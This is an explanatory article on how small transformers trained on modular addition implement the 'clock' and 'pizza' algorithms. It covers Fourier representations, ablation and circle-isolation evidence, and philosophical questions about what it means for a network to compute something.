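# Distinct learned algorithms behind identical modular arithmetic behavior in small transformers

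## The task, the networks and what it means to say that a network computes something

Modular addition means adding two whole numbers, dividing the sum by a fixed number p, and keeping only the remainder. On a clock face p is 12, so six hours after 8 o'clock is 2 o'clock, or 8 + 6 = 2 (mod 12). He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, call it a canonical problem for studying how neural networks learn. Although the task is simple to state, the networks that master it are complicated inside.

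Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two small transformers (the type of network that underlies today's language models) on modular addition with p = 59. Both networks learned to answer every sum correctly, but when the researchers examined their internals, they concluded that one network adds by a procedure they called the clock and the other by a procedure they called the pizza. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) disputes this, arguing that both networks carry out one abstract algorithm and differ only in low-level detail. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) uses the guarded phrase "claimed to learn" for both clocks and pizzas.

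The two networks give the same answer to every input, but researchers disagree about whether they work the same way. The disagreement is partly about the evidence and partly about what it takes for a network to compute something in one way rather than another.

### A task small enough to check in full

With p = 59, each input is a whole number from 0 to 58, so there are 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible pairs. A computer can quickly run a network on every pair and check every answer. A language model has far too many possible prompts to test them all, so claims about its behavior are always based on a sample of them.

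Zhong and colleagues trained on a random 80% of the pairs and tested on the rest. The inputs are arbitrary symbols that nothing in the training data identifies as numbers, so before training 7 is no closer to 8 than to 52. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, compare this kind of exercise to a Sudoku, because the training data fill in some cells of a table and the network has to fill in the rest.

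Power and colleagues also coined the term grokking for a network's sudden jump to near-perfect answers on held-back examples long after it has memorized the training examples. In one of their runs, on division modulo 97, the network fit the training examples within about 1,000 steps but needed close to a million steps to get the held-back examples right.

Researchers can study what changed inside the network during such a jump through mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from a trained network's weights and internal activity the steps that lead from input to output. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) did this for a transformer that had grokked modular addition. They found the procedure that Zhong and colleagues later named the clock.

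### One sum, step by step

When p = 59, the correct answer to 40 + 30 is 11, because the sum is 70 and 70 − 59 = 11. The one-layer transformers of Zhong and colleagues calculate this as follows.

The network first looks up each input in a learned table that has one row for each possible input. Each row is a vector, a list of 128 numbers, called the input's embedding. For the inputs 40 and 30, the network takes rows 40 and 30 and adds to each a vector that marks its position, first or second. The rows start out random, so any structure they have at the end comes from training.

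The network will produce its answer at the second position, which so far holds information only about the 30. Next, four attention heads add information about the 40. Each head makes a weighted mix of the vectors at the two positions, transforms the mix, and adds the result to the vector at the second position. In an ordinary transformer, and in the clock network, the weights of the mix depend on the inputs, so 40 and 30 may get a different mix from 40 and 31. The one deliberate difference in the pizza network's design is that the researchers fixed all these weights at 1, so its attention adds the vectors at the two positions together.

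The combined vector then enters the MLP layer, which has 512 units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the vector's 128 numbers by its own weights, then adds the products and a constant to get a single number, the preactivation. It then applies a function called ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so −0.8 becomes 0 and 1.3 stays 1.3.

Last, the network converts the neurons' outputs, along with the vector that entered the MLP layer, into 59 scores called logits, one for each candidate answer from 0 to 58. The candidate with the highest logit is the network's answer, which is 11 if training has gone well. Two networks can give the same answer even when their other 58 logits are quite different.

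A network of this size has roughly 210,000 adjustable numbers, far more than the 3,481 entries of the table it has to reproduce. It is large enough to memorize the table, which is partly why it is interesting that it ends up with a general method.

Without the ReLU, and with the attention weights fixed, no choice of parameters could solve the task. Every remaining step is linear, so each logit would be the sum of a part that depends only on a and a part that depends only on b. If the right answer always had the highest logit, the logits of the right answers, summed over all 3,481 pairs, would exceed the same sum for the answers that are one too high. But the two sums are equal. For a fixed a, as b runs through its 59 values, a + b lands on every candidate exactly once, and so does a + b + 1. The parts that depend on a therefore have the same total in both sums, and by the same reasoning so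 do the parts that depend on b. The addition must therefore rely on something nonlinear, which the network has in the ReLU and, in the ordinary transformer, in the attention weights that vary with the input.

### Why the numbers end up on a circle

A cosine wave of frequency k on the numbers 0 to p − 1 is the function cos(2πka/p). The wave goes through k full cycles as a runs from 0 to p. The matching sine wave is sin(2πka/p), and the two values are the coordinates of a point on a circle at the angle 2πka/p.

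A frequency is a way of arranging all 59 numbers around a circle. At frequency 1 they sit in their usual order, about 6 degrees apart. At frequency 17 each number sits 17/59 of a turn past the one before it. The next number around the circle after 0 is then 7, because 7 × 17 = 119, which is two full laps of 59 places plus one place.

The circular layout suits the task because positions on a circle repeat after a full turn, just as remainders repeat after every 59 numbers. At frequency 17, the number 40 sits 31/59 of the way around the circle and the number 30 sits 38/59 of the way around. These add up to 69/59, or a full turn plus 10/59, which is the position of 11, the remainder when 40 + 30 is divided by 59. If the numbers lay on a straight line, the network would need an extra step to subtract 59 from any total above 58.

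With only one circle, a small error can change the answer, because neighboring numbers lie so close together. Several circles help, because numbers that are neighbors at one frequency are usually well separated at another. The network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed, with p = 113, relied on five of the 56 possible frequencies. They called these five the key frequencies.

Nobody designed any of this into the networks. Power and colleagues already saw the numbers form a ring when they plotted the learned weights of a network for modular addition. In a simpler network without attention, He and colleagues found that each neuron's weights, read across the numbers in order, trace a cosine of a single frequency in every training run. The pattern is less universal in transformers. By the strict measure that Zhong and colleagues used, only about a third of their one-layer transformers had circular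 embeddings, and the debate over the Clock and Pizza algorithms mostly concerns those networks.

### Function, algorithm and implementation

The question "What does this network compute?" can be about which answers the network gives or about how it gets them. The standard way to separate the two comes from the vision scientist David Marr. *The Philosophy and the Approach* (Marr, 1982) describes a supermarket cash register at three levels. The top level is what the machine does and why. It adds, because addition fits our sense of how prices should combine. The middle level is how it adds, which includes a way of writing the numbers down (a representation) and a procedure for working on them (an algorithm). The bottom level is the physical device. A child who adds from right to left and carries may be following the same algorithm as the register, despite being physically very different.

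Multiplication by hand illustrates the difference between the top two levels, function and algorithm. To work out 13 × 24, most people learn to add 3 × 24 = 72 and 10 × 24 = 240 to get 312. In an older method, one doubles 24 repeatedly to get 48, 96 and 192, then uses the fact that 13 = 1 + 4 + 8 to add 24 + 96 + 192 = 312. Both methods compute the same function, but the written work shows that the algorithms differ, because 72 appears only in the first and 192 only in the second. Doing either calculation on an abacus would change only the implementation.

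Other cases are less clear. In the lattice method of multiplication, the pupil writes the products of single digits into a grid and adds along the diagonals. Ordinary long multiplication uses the same products in a different arrangement, so people can reasonably disagree about whether the lattice method is a second algorithm or the same one with a different layout. The clock and the pizza raise much the same difficulty.

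Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that people choose a network's training objective, so the top level is the part they understand best. This holds for the addition networks. The bottom level is also known, at least numerically, since anyone with the file can read every weight. People disagree about the middle level. Millière and Buckner (2024) place mechanistic interpretability at this level in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, and they give reasons why neither neighboring level can replace it. Matching inputs to outputs is poor evidence about mechanism, since different mechanisms can produce the same match, and a complete mathematical description of the network, with every multiplication written out, explains nothing by itself.

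Someone therefore has to propose which of the network's many operations belong together as a step. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) argues that without interpretation, one can apply Marr's levels to a trained network only trivially, by calling the embeddings "the representation" and the whole run from input to output "the algorithm". Any two networks with different weights would then run different algorithms, so saying that the clock and pizza networks do would tell us only that their weights differ.

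Marr's terminology also causes confusion, because he called the top level "computational", while many people who ask what a system computes mean the algorithm. For this reason, *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing consciousness in AI, renames Marr's top level "behavioral" and uses "computational" for the middle one.

Even the top level depends on how the symbols are interpreted. Power and colleagues note that addition modulo 96 and multiplication modulo 97 (excluding zero) are the same task for a network that receives arbitrary symbols. Renaming each number x as the remainder of 5^x on division by 97 turns 2, 3 and 5 into 25, 28 and 21, so 2 + 3 = 5 becomes 25 × 28 = 21 (mod 97). The renaming doesn't change the weights, so whether the network adds or multiplies depends on what its users take the symbols to stand for. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) uses this equivalence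 to analyze a transformer trained to multiply.

### Computing and believing

Philosophers of mind have long asked whether there is a fact about what goes on in a system beyond what it does. Realism here means the view that a system's inner organization determines what it computes or believes, whatever an outside interpreter would say. On this view, two systems could behave alike in every possible situation and still differ in what they compute or think.

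Interpretationism is the view that a system's mental states are the ones that the best overall interpretation of its behavior assigns to it. On this view, the system's inner workings matter only through the behavior they produce or would produce.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) illustrates the contrast with a thought experiment. An alien, Rudolfo, fits into American life as a tax lawyer and football fan, but nobody knows what is in his head. Interpretationists, the best known of whom are the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, can conclude from how he acts and would act that he believes a field goal is worth three points. Representationalists, who hold that a belief requires a suitable inner representation, would want to know more about what is inside him. Their view is the closest to realism about belief in that debate.

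Interpretationism, as defined, is about mental states and has no direct implications for which algorithm a machine runs. A person could consistently be a realist about computation and an interpretationist about belief. People also separate the two questions in ordinary life. If one pupil works out 13 × 24 by long multiplication and another by doubling, both end up believing that the answer is 312. Few people would conclude that the pupils hold different beliefs about the product because they computed it differently.

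The addition networks are weak candidates for having beliefs. On Dennett's account, attributing beliefs to a system is justified only if it makes the system's behavior easier to predict than a description of its design does. For these networks, the design description "it adds modulo 59" already predicts all 3,481 answers.

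## The clock algorithm: adding numbers by adding angles

A meeting that starts at 10 o'clock and lasts three hours ends at 1 o'clock. You can work this out on a clock face by turning the hour hand from 10 through the angle for three hours and reading the number where it stops. Zhong and colleagues use this example to explain the algorithm they call the clock. Nanda and colleagues, who found it in a trained transformer, call it Fourier multiplication because it represents each number by waves and multiplies the waves.

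### From two angles to an answer

Each hour on a clock face covers 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. The angles add up to 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°. The number at 60° is 2, so 8 + 6 ≡ 2 (mod 12).

The network's embeddings don't contain the angles themselves, though. They contain the coordinates of the points on the circle, the cosine and sine of each angle, and adding coordinates is not the same as adding angles. To get the coordinates of the combined angle, the clock algorithm relies on two identities from school trigonometry:

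cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The number 8 has coordinates (−0.5, −0.87), and 6 has (−1, 0). The first identity gives (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5, and the second gives (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87. The point (0.5, 0.87) lies at 60°, the position of 2.

The network also has to score all 12 candidate answers. In the clock algorithm, a candidate's score is the cosine of the angle between its position and the computed point. When the computed point is at 2, candidate 2 scores 1, candidates 1 and 3 each score 0.87, and candidate 8, on the opposite side of the clock face, scores −1.

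For any modulus p and frequency k, let w = 2πk/p, so that the number a sits at the angle wa. The algorithm then has four steps:

1. Look up cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb) in the embedding table.
2. Multiply these in pairs and combine the products into cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)).
3. For each candidate c, compute cos(w(a+b−c)), which equals cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc).
4. Do the same at several frequencies and add up the results to get the logit of c.

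Only step 2 is difficult for a network, because it multiplies a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. This multiplication requires nonlinearity, which can come from the attention weights, the ReLU or both. Step 1 is easy because the embedding table has a separate row for each number, so it can hold any function of that number. In step 3, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants for each candidate, so the network can store them as weights and take a weighted sum, and step 4 is just addition.

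### Why one frequency is not enough

In exact arithmetic, one frequency would be enough when p is prime, because cos(w(a+b−c)) reaches its maximum of 1 only at the right answer. But the margin over wrong answers can be tiny. With p = 113 and k = 1, neighboring numbers are about 3 degrees apart, so an answer next to the right one scores about 0.998. A network could widen the gap by scaling up its weights, but Nanda and colleagues trained theirs with weight decay, a constant pull toward smaller weights.

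Using another frequency only changes which wrong answer scores close to the right one. At k = 14, the candidate 8 places from the right answer also scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112, one short of 113. But it scores −0.99 at k = 35, so its scores at the two frequencies add to almost 0, against 2 for the right answer.

With two frequencies, the candidate 16 places away still scores almost as high as the right answer, with 0.99 at k = 14 and 0.96 at k = 35. A third frequency, k = 52, gives it −0.65. If all five frequencies the network learned (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the next-highest candidate about 2.6. The immediate neighbors, which were the highest-scoring wrong answers at k = 1, score about −2. The waves all peak at the right answer and partly cancel everywhere else, which physicists call constructive and destructive interference.

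### The trained network and its waves

Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on about 3,830 (30%) of the 12,769 possible pairs for p = 113 and tested it on the rest. It was the same size as the networks of Zhong and colleagues, but its input had a third token, an equals sign after the two numbers, and it gave its answer at that position. Training ran for 40,000 epochs (passes through the training pairs). The network soon fit the training pairs but took around 10,000 epochs to get nearly all the held-back pairs right.

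The researchers looked for structure in the weights using the discrete Fourier transform, which rewrites any list of 113 numbers as a constant plus a cosine wave and a sine wave at each of 56 frequencies. The transform loses no information. A random list needs all the frequencies, so a list that needs only a few has a strong periodic pattern.

The embedding table used only six frequencies, and the later parts of the network made significant use of only the five key ones. For example, the attention weights of the first head varied with frequency 35, and the output of the first neuron varied with frequency 42. The logits, treated as a function of both inputs, had only 20 sizable components. For each key frequency, these were the four products of a sine or cosine of a with a sine or cosine of b.

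A memorized table of answers probably wouldn't show this pattern, since the inputs are arbitrary symbols and nothing would make their entries form five waves. But the waves alone don't identify the algorithm, because a network could combine them in more than one way. Zhong and colleagues also found circular embeddings in their pizza network.

### What the neurons pass on

Almost everything that affects the answer passes through the 512 neurons. When Nanda and colleagues cut the path that bypasses them, the network's accuracy didn't change, so they could focus on the one 113-by-512 weight matrix that converts the neurons' outputs into logits.

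Such a grid could depend on as many as 113 independent weighted sums of the neurons' outputs. Nanda and colleagues reproduced it with an error of less than 0.55% of its overall size using only ten, one for the cosine and one for the sine at each key frequency.

Each of the ten sums was close to what step 2 of the algorithm should produce. The sum for the cosine at frequency 14 was roughly 44.6 cos(wa)cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa)sin(wb), which is very nearly 44 cos(w(a+b)) by the angle-addition identity. In each sum, a single term of the predicted form accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation over all pairs of inputs.

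The final scores (logits) fit the algorithm too. A weighted sum of five cosines of the form cos(w(a+b−c)) accounted for 95% of the variation in about 1.4 million logits, one for each of 113 candidate answers to each of 12,769 pairs.

So the neurons' outputs contain the sum of the angles, and the network reads its answer from them. But a good fit to the logits doesn't show how the network computed that sum. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) fitted formulas to the logits of a transformer with constant attention, the design that Zhong and colleagues associate with the pizza algorithm. The clock formula accounted for 98% of the variation, and the pizza formula for only 86%. Yip and colleagues still concluded that the network ran the pizza algorithm, with some smaller waves on top that made its logits look more like a clock's.

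Nanda and colleagues also examined the neurons one at a time. For 433 of the 512, a formula using waves of a single frequency and products of two such waves accounted for more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's output. The neurons fell into groups by frequency. For example, the 44 neurons in the frequency 14 group affected the logits almost entirely through the cosine and sine of that frequency. This supports step 4 of the algorithm, because it means the network handles each circle more or less separately and combines the results only in the logits.

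The formulas contain the products that the clock algorithm needs, but they only summarize each neuron's output. They don't explain how a weighted sum followed by ReLU yields a product.

### Removing parts of the network

A network can contain a pattern that doesn't affect its output. To test whether the waves mattered, Nanda and colleagues used ablation, which means removing or replacing a part and measuring the effect. They measured the effect on the loss, which is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the network assigns to the right answer. A perfect network has a loss of 0, and one that assigns equal probability to all 113 answers has a loss of about 4.7.

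| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the outputs of 433 neurons with the fitted formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) parts of the neurons' outputs | 0.00000006 |
| Keep only the ten weighted sums | 0.00000012 |
| Remove the ten weighted sums | 5.27 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 0.00000007 |

Without the ten weighted sums, the network did worse than guessing. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the logits also raised the loss considerably, while removing any of the other 51 did not.

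The result in the last row is more surprising. To keep only the key frequencies, the researchers deleted all but 40 of the 12,769 wave components of the logits, and the loss fell by 70%. This is a tiny improvement in practice, because the network was already almost certain of every answer. But if the clock account had left out something the network needed, the loss should have gone up. The deleted components were mostly noise, probably including remnants of the answers the network had memorized early in training.

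These results rule out the possibility that the waves are a side effect of some other calculation that produces the answers. They are less informative about step 2, because all the changes in the table affect the neurons' outputs or the logits, which come after the multiplication. A network that computed cos(w(a+b)) in a different way would pass the same tests.

### Other runs, and the course of training

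Nanda and colleagues repeated the analysis on four more networks that differed only in their random starting point. Each network used three or four key frequencies, but the frequencies varied between networks. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53. In all four, removing the key frequencies raised the loss above that of random guessing, and removing everything else lowered the loss.

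They also varied the modulus, the number of layers and the share of pairs used for training, and concluded that every network that had weight decay and learned the task used some variation of the algorithm. The clock describes some networks much less completely than the main one. One network, trained on 80% of the pairs, had only two key frequencies, and the cosine formula accounted for just 64% of the variation in its logits. In some networks trained with dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training) instead of weight decay, the figure was between 71% and 74%, and the embeddings were not concentrated in a few frequencies.

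The study aimed to explain grokking, and once the researchers knew the algorithm, they could trace how it had formed. They used saved copies of the main network to measure how much its performance at each stage of training depended on the five frequencies of the finished version. For about the first 1,400 epochs, it didn't depend on them at all, because the network was memorizing. Over the next 8,000 epochs, its performance on the training pairs relied increasingly on the five frequencies, while its answers to held-back pairs stayed poor. Then, between about 9,400 and 14,000 epochs, weight decay removed the memorized answers, and accuracy on the held-back pairs rose sharply.

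The apparently sudden improvement in the network's answers therefore came at the end of a long, gradual build-up. This is good evidence for the clock account, because the researchers had identified the key frequencies from the finished network alone. If the frequencies were an artifact of the analysis, there would be little reason for them to grow steadily thousands of epochs before the answers improved.

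### Where the products come from

Nanda and colleagues traced part of the multiplication to the attention heads. At the equals sign, each head gives a share A of its attention to the first number and almost all the rest, 1 − A, to the second. The researchers found that A was close to 0.5 + α(cos(wa) − cos(wb)), plus a similar term with sines, where α is a constant that differs from head to head. The head's output is A times a vector for a plus (1 − A) times a vector for b. If those vectors contain cos(wa) and cos(wb), and one leaves the sine term aside, the result is

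½(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) + α(cos(wa) − cos(wb))²

Expanding the square gives a term −2cos(wa)cos(wb), the kind of product that step 2 requires. It also gives the squares of the two cosines, each depending on only one input.

However, only two of the four heads work this way, one at frequency 35 and the other at frequency 52. The other two have opposite attention patterns that cancel out, so together they just add the vectors for a and b at all five frequencies. Attention therefore computes almost no products at frequencies 14, 41 and 42, and the ReLU neurons must compute them from the summed vectors.

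The 2023 paper shows that these products are present in the neurons' outputs but doesn't explain how the neurons compute them. Yip and colleagues point out this gap and describe the MLP layer as a remaining black box in a network researchers thought they understood. Similarly, He and colleagues criticize earlier work for identifying single-frequency neurons without fully explaining how they combine into a solution.

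A neuron can produce a product from a sum. If it added x and y and then squared the result, its output would be (x + y)² = x² + 2xy + y², which contains the product xy. ReLU doesn't square its input, but its graph bends at zero, and that bend has a similar effect when many neurons with different offsets combine their outputs.

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves a similar result for a network without attention. Each neuron adds a cosine of a and a cosine of b, each shifted by a random amount, and then applies ReLU. The neuron's output weight for candidate c is a cosine of c, shifted by the sum of those two amounts. As the number of neurons grows, the probability that the network gives the right answer approaches 1. Each neuron's average contribution to the score of c is proportional to cos(w(a+b−c)), as in step 3 of the clock, even though no neuron multiplies the two inputs' cosines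 together.

Trained networks seem to do something similar, but with shifts spaced evenly instead of randomly. In He and colleagues' two-layer networks, the shifts within each frequency were spaced almost evenly around the circle, so the errors of individual neurons canceled out, much as in a majority vote. Yip and colleagues found roughly even spacing in their constant-attention transformer, and they interpret its MLP layer as estimating the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles, one per neuron.

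Neither account was worked out for a network with ordinary, input-dependent attention like the one Nanda and colleagues studied. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* goes further and models each first-layer neuron in clock networks, too, as a sum of cosines, one for each input.

This matters for what counts as a clock. Zhong and colleagues treat multiplication as essential to the algorithm and say that attention can supply it. In the original network, the evidence of multiplication is good at two of the five frequencies. At the other three, the evidence shows that the network produces the cosine and sine of the combined angle, but not that it computes them by the clock's method.

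### An algorithm that can be found and tested

In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2023), Neel Nanda compared mechanistic interpretability to recovering a program's source code from its compiled version. The comparison holds only if there is something definite to recover, and the work on modular addition was the best evidence at the time that there is. Nanda and colleagues presented this work as proof that researchers can "fully reverse engineer" a trained network.

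"Fully" was too strong, because the paper explained little about the MLP layer. But the work did support a more modest claim, that a trained network has an algorithm which people can discover, write down in a few lines and test. The network learned to use trigonometry without being told to. The researchers inferred the algorithm from the weights and used it to make predictions that could have turned out wrong, such as which of the 56 frequencies the network could do without.

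*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) presented the clock as a special case of a method for a much wider class of operations. In 2026, *The Discrete-Log Clock* still relied on the angle-addition identities, which it attributed to the attention and MLP layers jointly. Nanda and colleagues had reported the clock algorithm in every network that learned the task with weight decay, so it was natural to expect that other small transformers trained on modular addition would also use it.

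## The pizza algorithm and the case for several learned algorithms

Zhong and colleagues tested that expectation by fixing the attention weights, which normally vary with the input and were the only means of multiplication that Nanda and colleagues had traced. The resulting network's internal activity didn't match the clock algorithm. They worked out a second algorithm that did match, the pizza, and concluded that small changes in a network's design or initialization can lead it to learn a qualitatively different algorithm.

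### From a midpoint to an answer

The pizza algorithm starts with the same circle as the clock algorithm, with each number a at the angle wa. It then averages the two inputs' points to get the midpoint of the line between them, which is usually inside the circle rather than on the rim, where the clock algorithm works.

On the 12-hour clock face, 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°, with coordinates (−0.5, −0.87) and (−1, 0). Their midpoint is (−0.75, −0.43), which is at an angle of 210° and a distance of 0.87 from the center of the circle. Doubling 210° gives 420°, a full turn plus 60°, and the number at 60° is 2, the right answer.

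This works because the midpoint's direction is the average of the two angles, and twice the average is the sum. The general formulas come from the school identities for adding two cosines or two sines:

½(cos wa + cos wb) = cos(w(a−b)/2) · cos(w(a+b)/2)

½(sin wa + sin wb) = cos(w(a−b)/2) · sin(w(a+b)/2)

The factor cos(w(a−b)/2) appears in both coordinates of the midpoint and depends only on the difference between the inputs. Its absolute value is the midpoint's distance from the center. The other factors are the coordinates of a point at the angle w(a+b)/2, which depends only on the sum.

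When the shared factor is negative, the midpoint lies on the opposite side of the center. For example, 11 and 3 also add up to 2 (mod 12). They are at 330° and 90°, which average to 210°, but their midpoint is at 30°. The result is still correct because doubling 30° also gives 60°.

All pairs that add up to 2 therefore have midpoints on one line through the center, at 30° on one side and 210° on the other. Each of the 12 answers has its own line, and neighboring lines are 15° apart. The area closer to one line than to any other forms two opposite slices of the circle, like those of a pizza. To find the answer, the network has to determine which pair of slices the midpoint is in.

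Attention with fixed weights can do the averaging, because averaging is linear. Doubling the angle is not linear, so the ReLU neurons have to do it. Two neurons are enough to compute an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and absolute values can double an angle approximately:

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

Both sides equal 1 at 0°, 0 at 45° and −1 at 90°, and they never differ by more than 0.17. For 8 + 6, the midpoint's coordinates give 0.75 − 0.43 = 0.32 as the first coordinate of the doubled point. The same calculation with the axes turned by 45° gives 0.61 as the second coordinate. The point (0.32, 0.61) lies at about 63°, and the nearest number on the clock face is still 2.

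The last step is the same as in the clock. The network compares the doubled point with the position of each candidate c, which on one circle gives the logit

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The second factor is the clock's score. For 8 + 6 the first factor is 0.87, so every candidate gets 0.87 times its clock score. Candidate 2 gets 0.87 instead of 1, and candidates 1 and 3 get 0.75 instead of 0.87. The right answer still scores highest, but by a smaller margin.

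Zhong and colleagues prove that any weighted sum of cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb that treats the two inputs alike contains the extra factor cos(w(a−b)/2), so the factor doesn't depend on this particular way of doubling the angle. They therefore define the pizza algorithm by the presence of this factor in the logits and allow the exact steps to vary between networks.

### Numbers on opposite sides of the circle

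The midpoint doesn't determine the sum when the two inputs are directly opposite each other. On the clock face, 1 is at 30° and 7 is at 210°, so their midpoint is the center of the circle. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the center, although 1 + 7 = 8 and 2 + 8 = 10. Averaging the points therefore loses the information the network needs to tell these pairs apart. The clock algorithm avoids this problem because it adds the angles, and 30° + 210° = 240°, the position of 8.

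When p is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. With p = 59, every frequency has pairs whose midpoint is only 0.027 from the center. The constant-attention network of Zhong and colleagues relied on frequencies 17, 3 and 44, where the midpoints of 40 and 30 are 0.93, 0.03 and 0.13 from the center. If the three circles have equal weight, the right answer to 40 + 30, which is 11, gets a total score of 1.1. The right answer to 30 + 30 gets 3, because the two points coincide on every circle.

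A pizza network needs several circles for two reasons. As in the clock, they separate candidate answers that are neighbors on any one circle. Also, two inputs that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another.

### Comparing the two networks

Zhong and colleagues call the constant-attention network Model A and the ordinary transformer Model B. One sentence of their paper says Model A uses the clock algorithm, but in all their measurements it uses the pizza algorithm. They first compare the models' gradients. The gradient of a logit with respect to an embedding describes how much the logit changes when each number in the embedding changes slightly.

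Because the clock multiplies the inputs' coordinates, the effect of a small change to a's embedding depends on b, and the reverse. The two gradients therefore usually differ. In the pizza, the inputs matter only through their average, so the gradients are the same. The researchers turned this into a metric called gradient symmetricity:

s = average over (a, b, c) of sim(∂Q(a,b,c)/∂E(a), ∂Q(a,b,c)/∂E(b))

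Q(a,b,c) is the logit of candidate c for the inputs a and b, and E(a) and E(b) are the inputs' embeddings. Sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The researchers measured 99.37% for Model A and 33.36% for Model B, using 100 random combinations of a, b and c.

Model A's symmetricity is weaker evidence than it looks. Model A's attention adds the two input vectors, and everything later in the network depends only on their sum, apart from a direct path that carries the second input's vector past the attention heads. The gradients would therefore be nearly identical whatever the model did with that sum. Model B's symmetricity is also some way from that of an exact clock, which would average about 0 because the clock's two gradients are at an angle of w(a−b) to each other on each circle.

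The second comparison uses the correct logit, the score of the right answer. In the pizza it contains the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, so it should depend on the difference between the inputs. In Model A, pairs with the same difference did have nearly the same correct logit, while Model B showed no such pattern. The metric for this is distance irrelevance:

q = [average over d of std(L(i, i+d) for all i)] / [std(L(i, j) for all i and j)]

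L(i, j) is the correct logit for the inputs i and j, and std is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. The numerator is the average spread within the 59 groups of pairs that share the same difference d. If the correct logit depended only on the difference, no group would have any spread and q would be 0. If the difference had no effect, q would be close to 1. q was 0.17 for Model A and 0.85 for Model B.

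The metric is not very informative about how closely a network matches an exact clock. An exact clock gives the right answer the same score for every pair, so q would be zero divided by zero. In a real clock network, q describes the small irregularities that remain in those scores.

### Isolating one circle at a time

When several circles contribute to a logit, their patterns overlap. Zhong and colleagues separated the circles using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. In both networks, the main components of the embedding table came in pairs, and each pair formed a circle. The researchers kept only one pair in the table and ran the rest of the network unchanged, a procedure they call circle isolation.

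They then compared all of Model A's logits (59 candidates for each of 3,481 pairs) with the two formulas. The table gives the share of the variation each formula accounted for.

| Circle kept in Model A | Pizza formula | Clock formula |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency 17 | 99.18% | 75.41% |
| Frequency 3 | 99.18% | 75.62% |
| Frequency 44 | 99.28% | 75.38% |

The two formulas overlap so much that the clock formula would fit any pizza fairly well, so a figure of 75% is little evidence that the clock is a fair approximation of what Model A does. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, generated artificial logits from the exact pizza formula and found that clock waves accounted for 81% of their variation. The pizza formula accounted for the same share of the variation in logits generated from the clock formula.

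Isolating circles also affected which sums the networks got right. With only one circle, Model A got 32.8% of the sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b. With the first six components, which form three circles, it got 91.4% right. Model B's accuracy with one circle didn't depend on a − b, and with six components it was 100%.

The paper's best evidence for the pizza algorithm is that it predicts which sums should fail when only one circle is left, and those sums did fail. Fixed attention weights alone would not guarantee this result. The clock algorithm predicted Model B's behavior less well, because Model B's isolated logits varied with the sum a + b, which the clock formula does not explain. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the network adds the angles accurately but is imprecise when it converts the result into logits.

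Model A's embeddings also contained three fainter circles, each with double the frequency of one of the main circles. On the clock face, doubling the frequency moves 1 from 30° to 60° and 7 from 210° to 420°, which is also 60°. Two numbers that were opposite now coincide, and their midpoint is on the rim. Their sum, 8, has its usual position at 240°, directly opposite that midpoint. So a network can pick out the right answer by giving the highest score to the candidate farthest from the midpoint, which amounts to the formula

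−cos(w(a−b)) · cos(w(a+b−c))

For opposite inputs, this formula gives the right answer a score of 1, while the main circle gives it 0. For identical inputs, such as 1 + 1, the formula gives the right answer −1, so the extra circle is useful only as a supplement to the main one. Zhong and colleagues call these extra circles accompanying pizzas. When they isolated each of the three accompanying pizzas, the formula accounted for 97% to 98% of the variation in the logits.

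In the finished network, the accompanying pizzas made little difference. The three main circles alone gave 99.7% accuracy, and the accompanying pizzas alone gave 16.7%. (The 91.4% above is lower presumably because the six largest components are not exactly the three main circles.) The accompanying pizzas may matter more during training. In a constant-attention network that had trained for only 600 epochs, removing one lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%. The researchers guess that these extra circles form early to cover the cases the main circles handle poorly, and later fade because of weight decay.

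### Between constant and ordinary attention

Two networks can differ by chance, so Zhong and colleagues trained many more with settings between those of Model A and Model B. They introduced a number α, the attention rate, and replaced each head's table of attention weights M with

M′ = αM + (1 − α)J

where J is a table of ones. At α = 0 attention is constant, as in Model A, and at α = 1 it is ordinary, as in Model B. (Yip and colleagues describe the scale the other way round.) In one set of one-layer transformers the researchers varied only the attention rate. In a second set they also varied the width, the length of the vectors that the network works with, from 32 to 512. A third set had two to four layers.

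Among the one-layer networks with circular embeddings, most with a low attention rate were pizzas and most with a high rate were clocks. The change was sharp enough that the researchers call it a phase transition. Wider networks needed a higher attention rate to become clocks, and the boundary was almost a straight line on a plot of attention rate and width.

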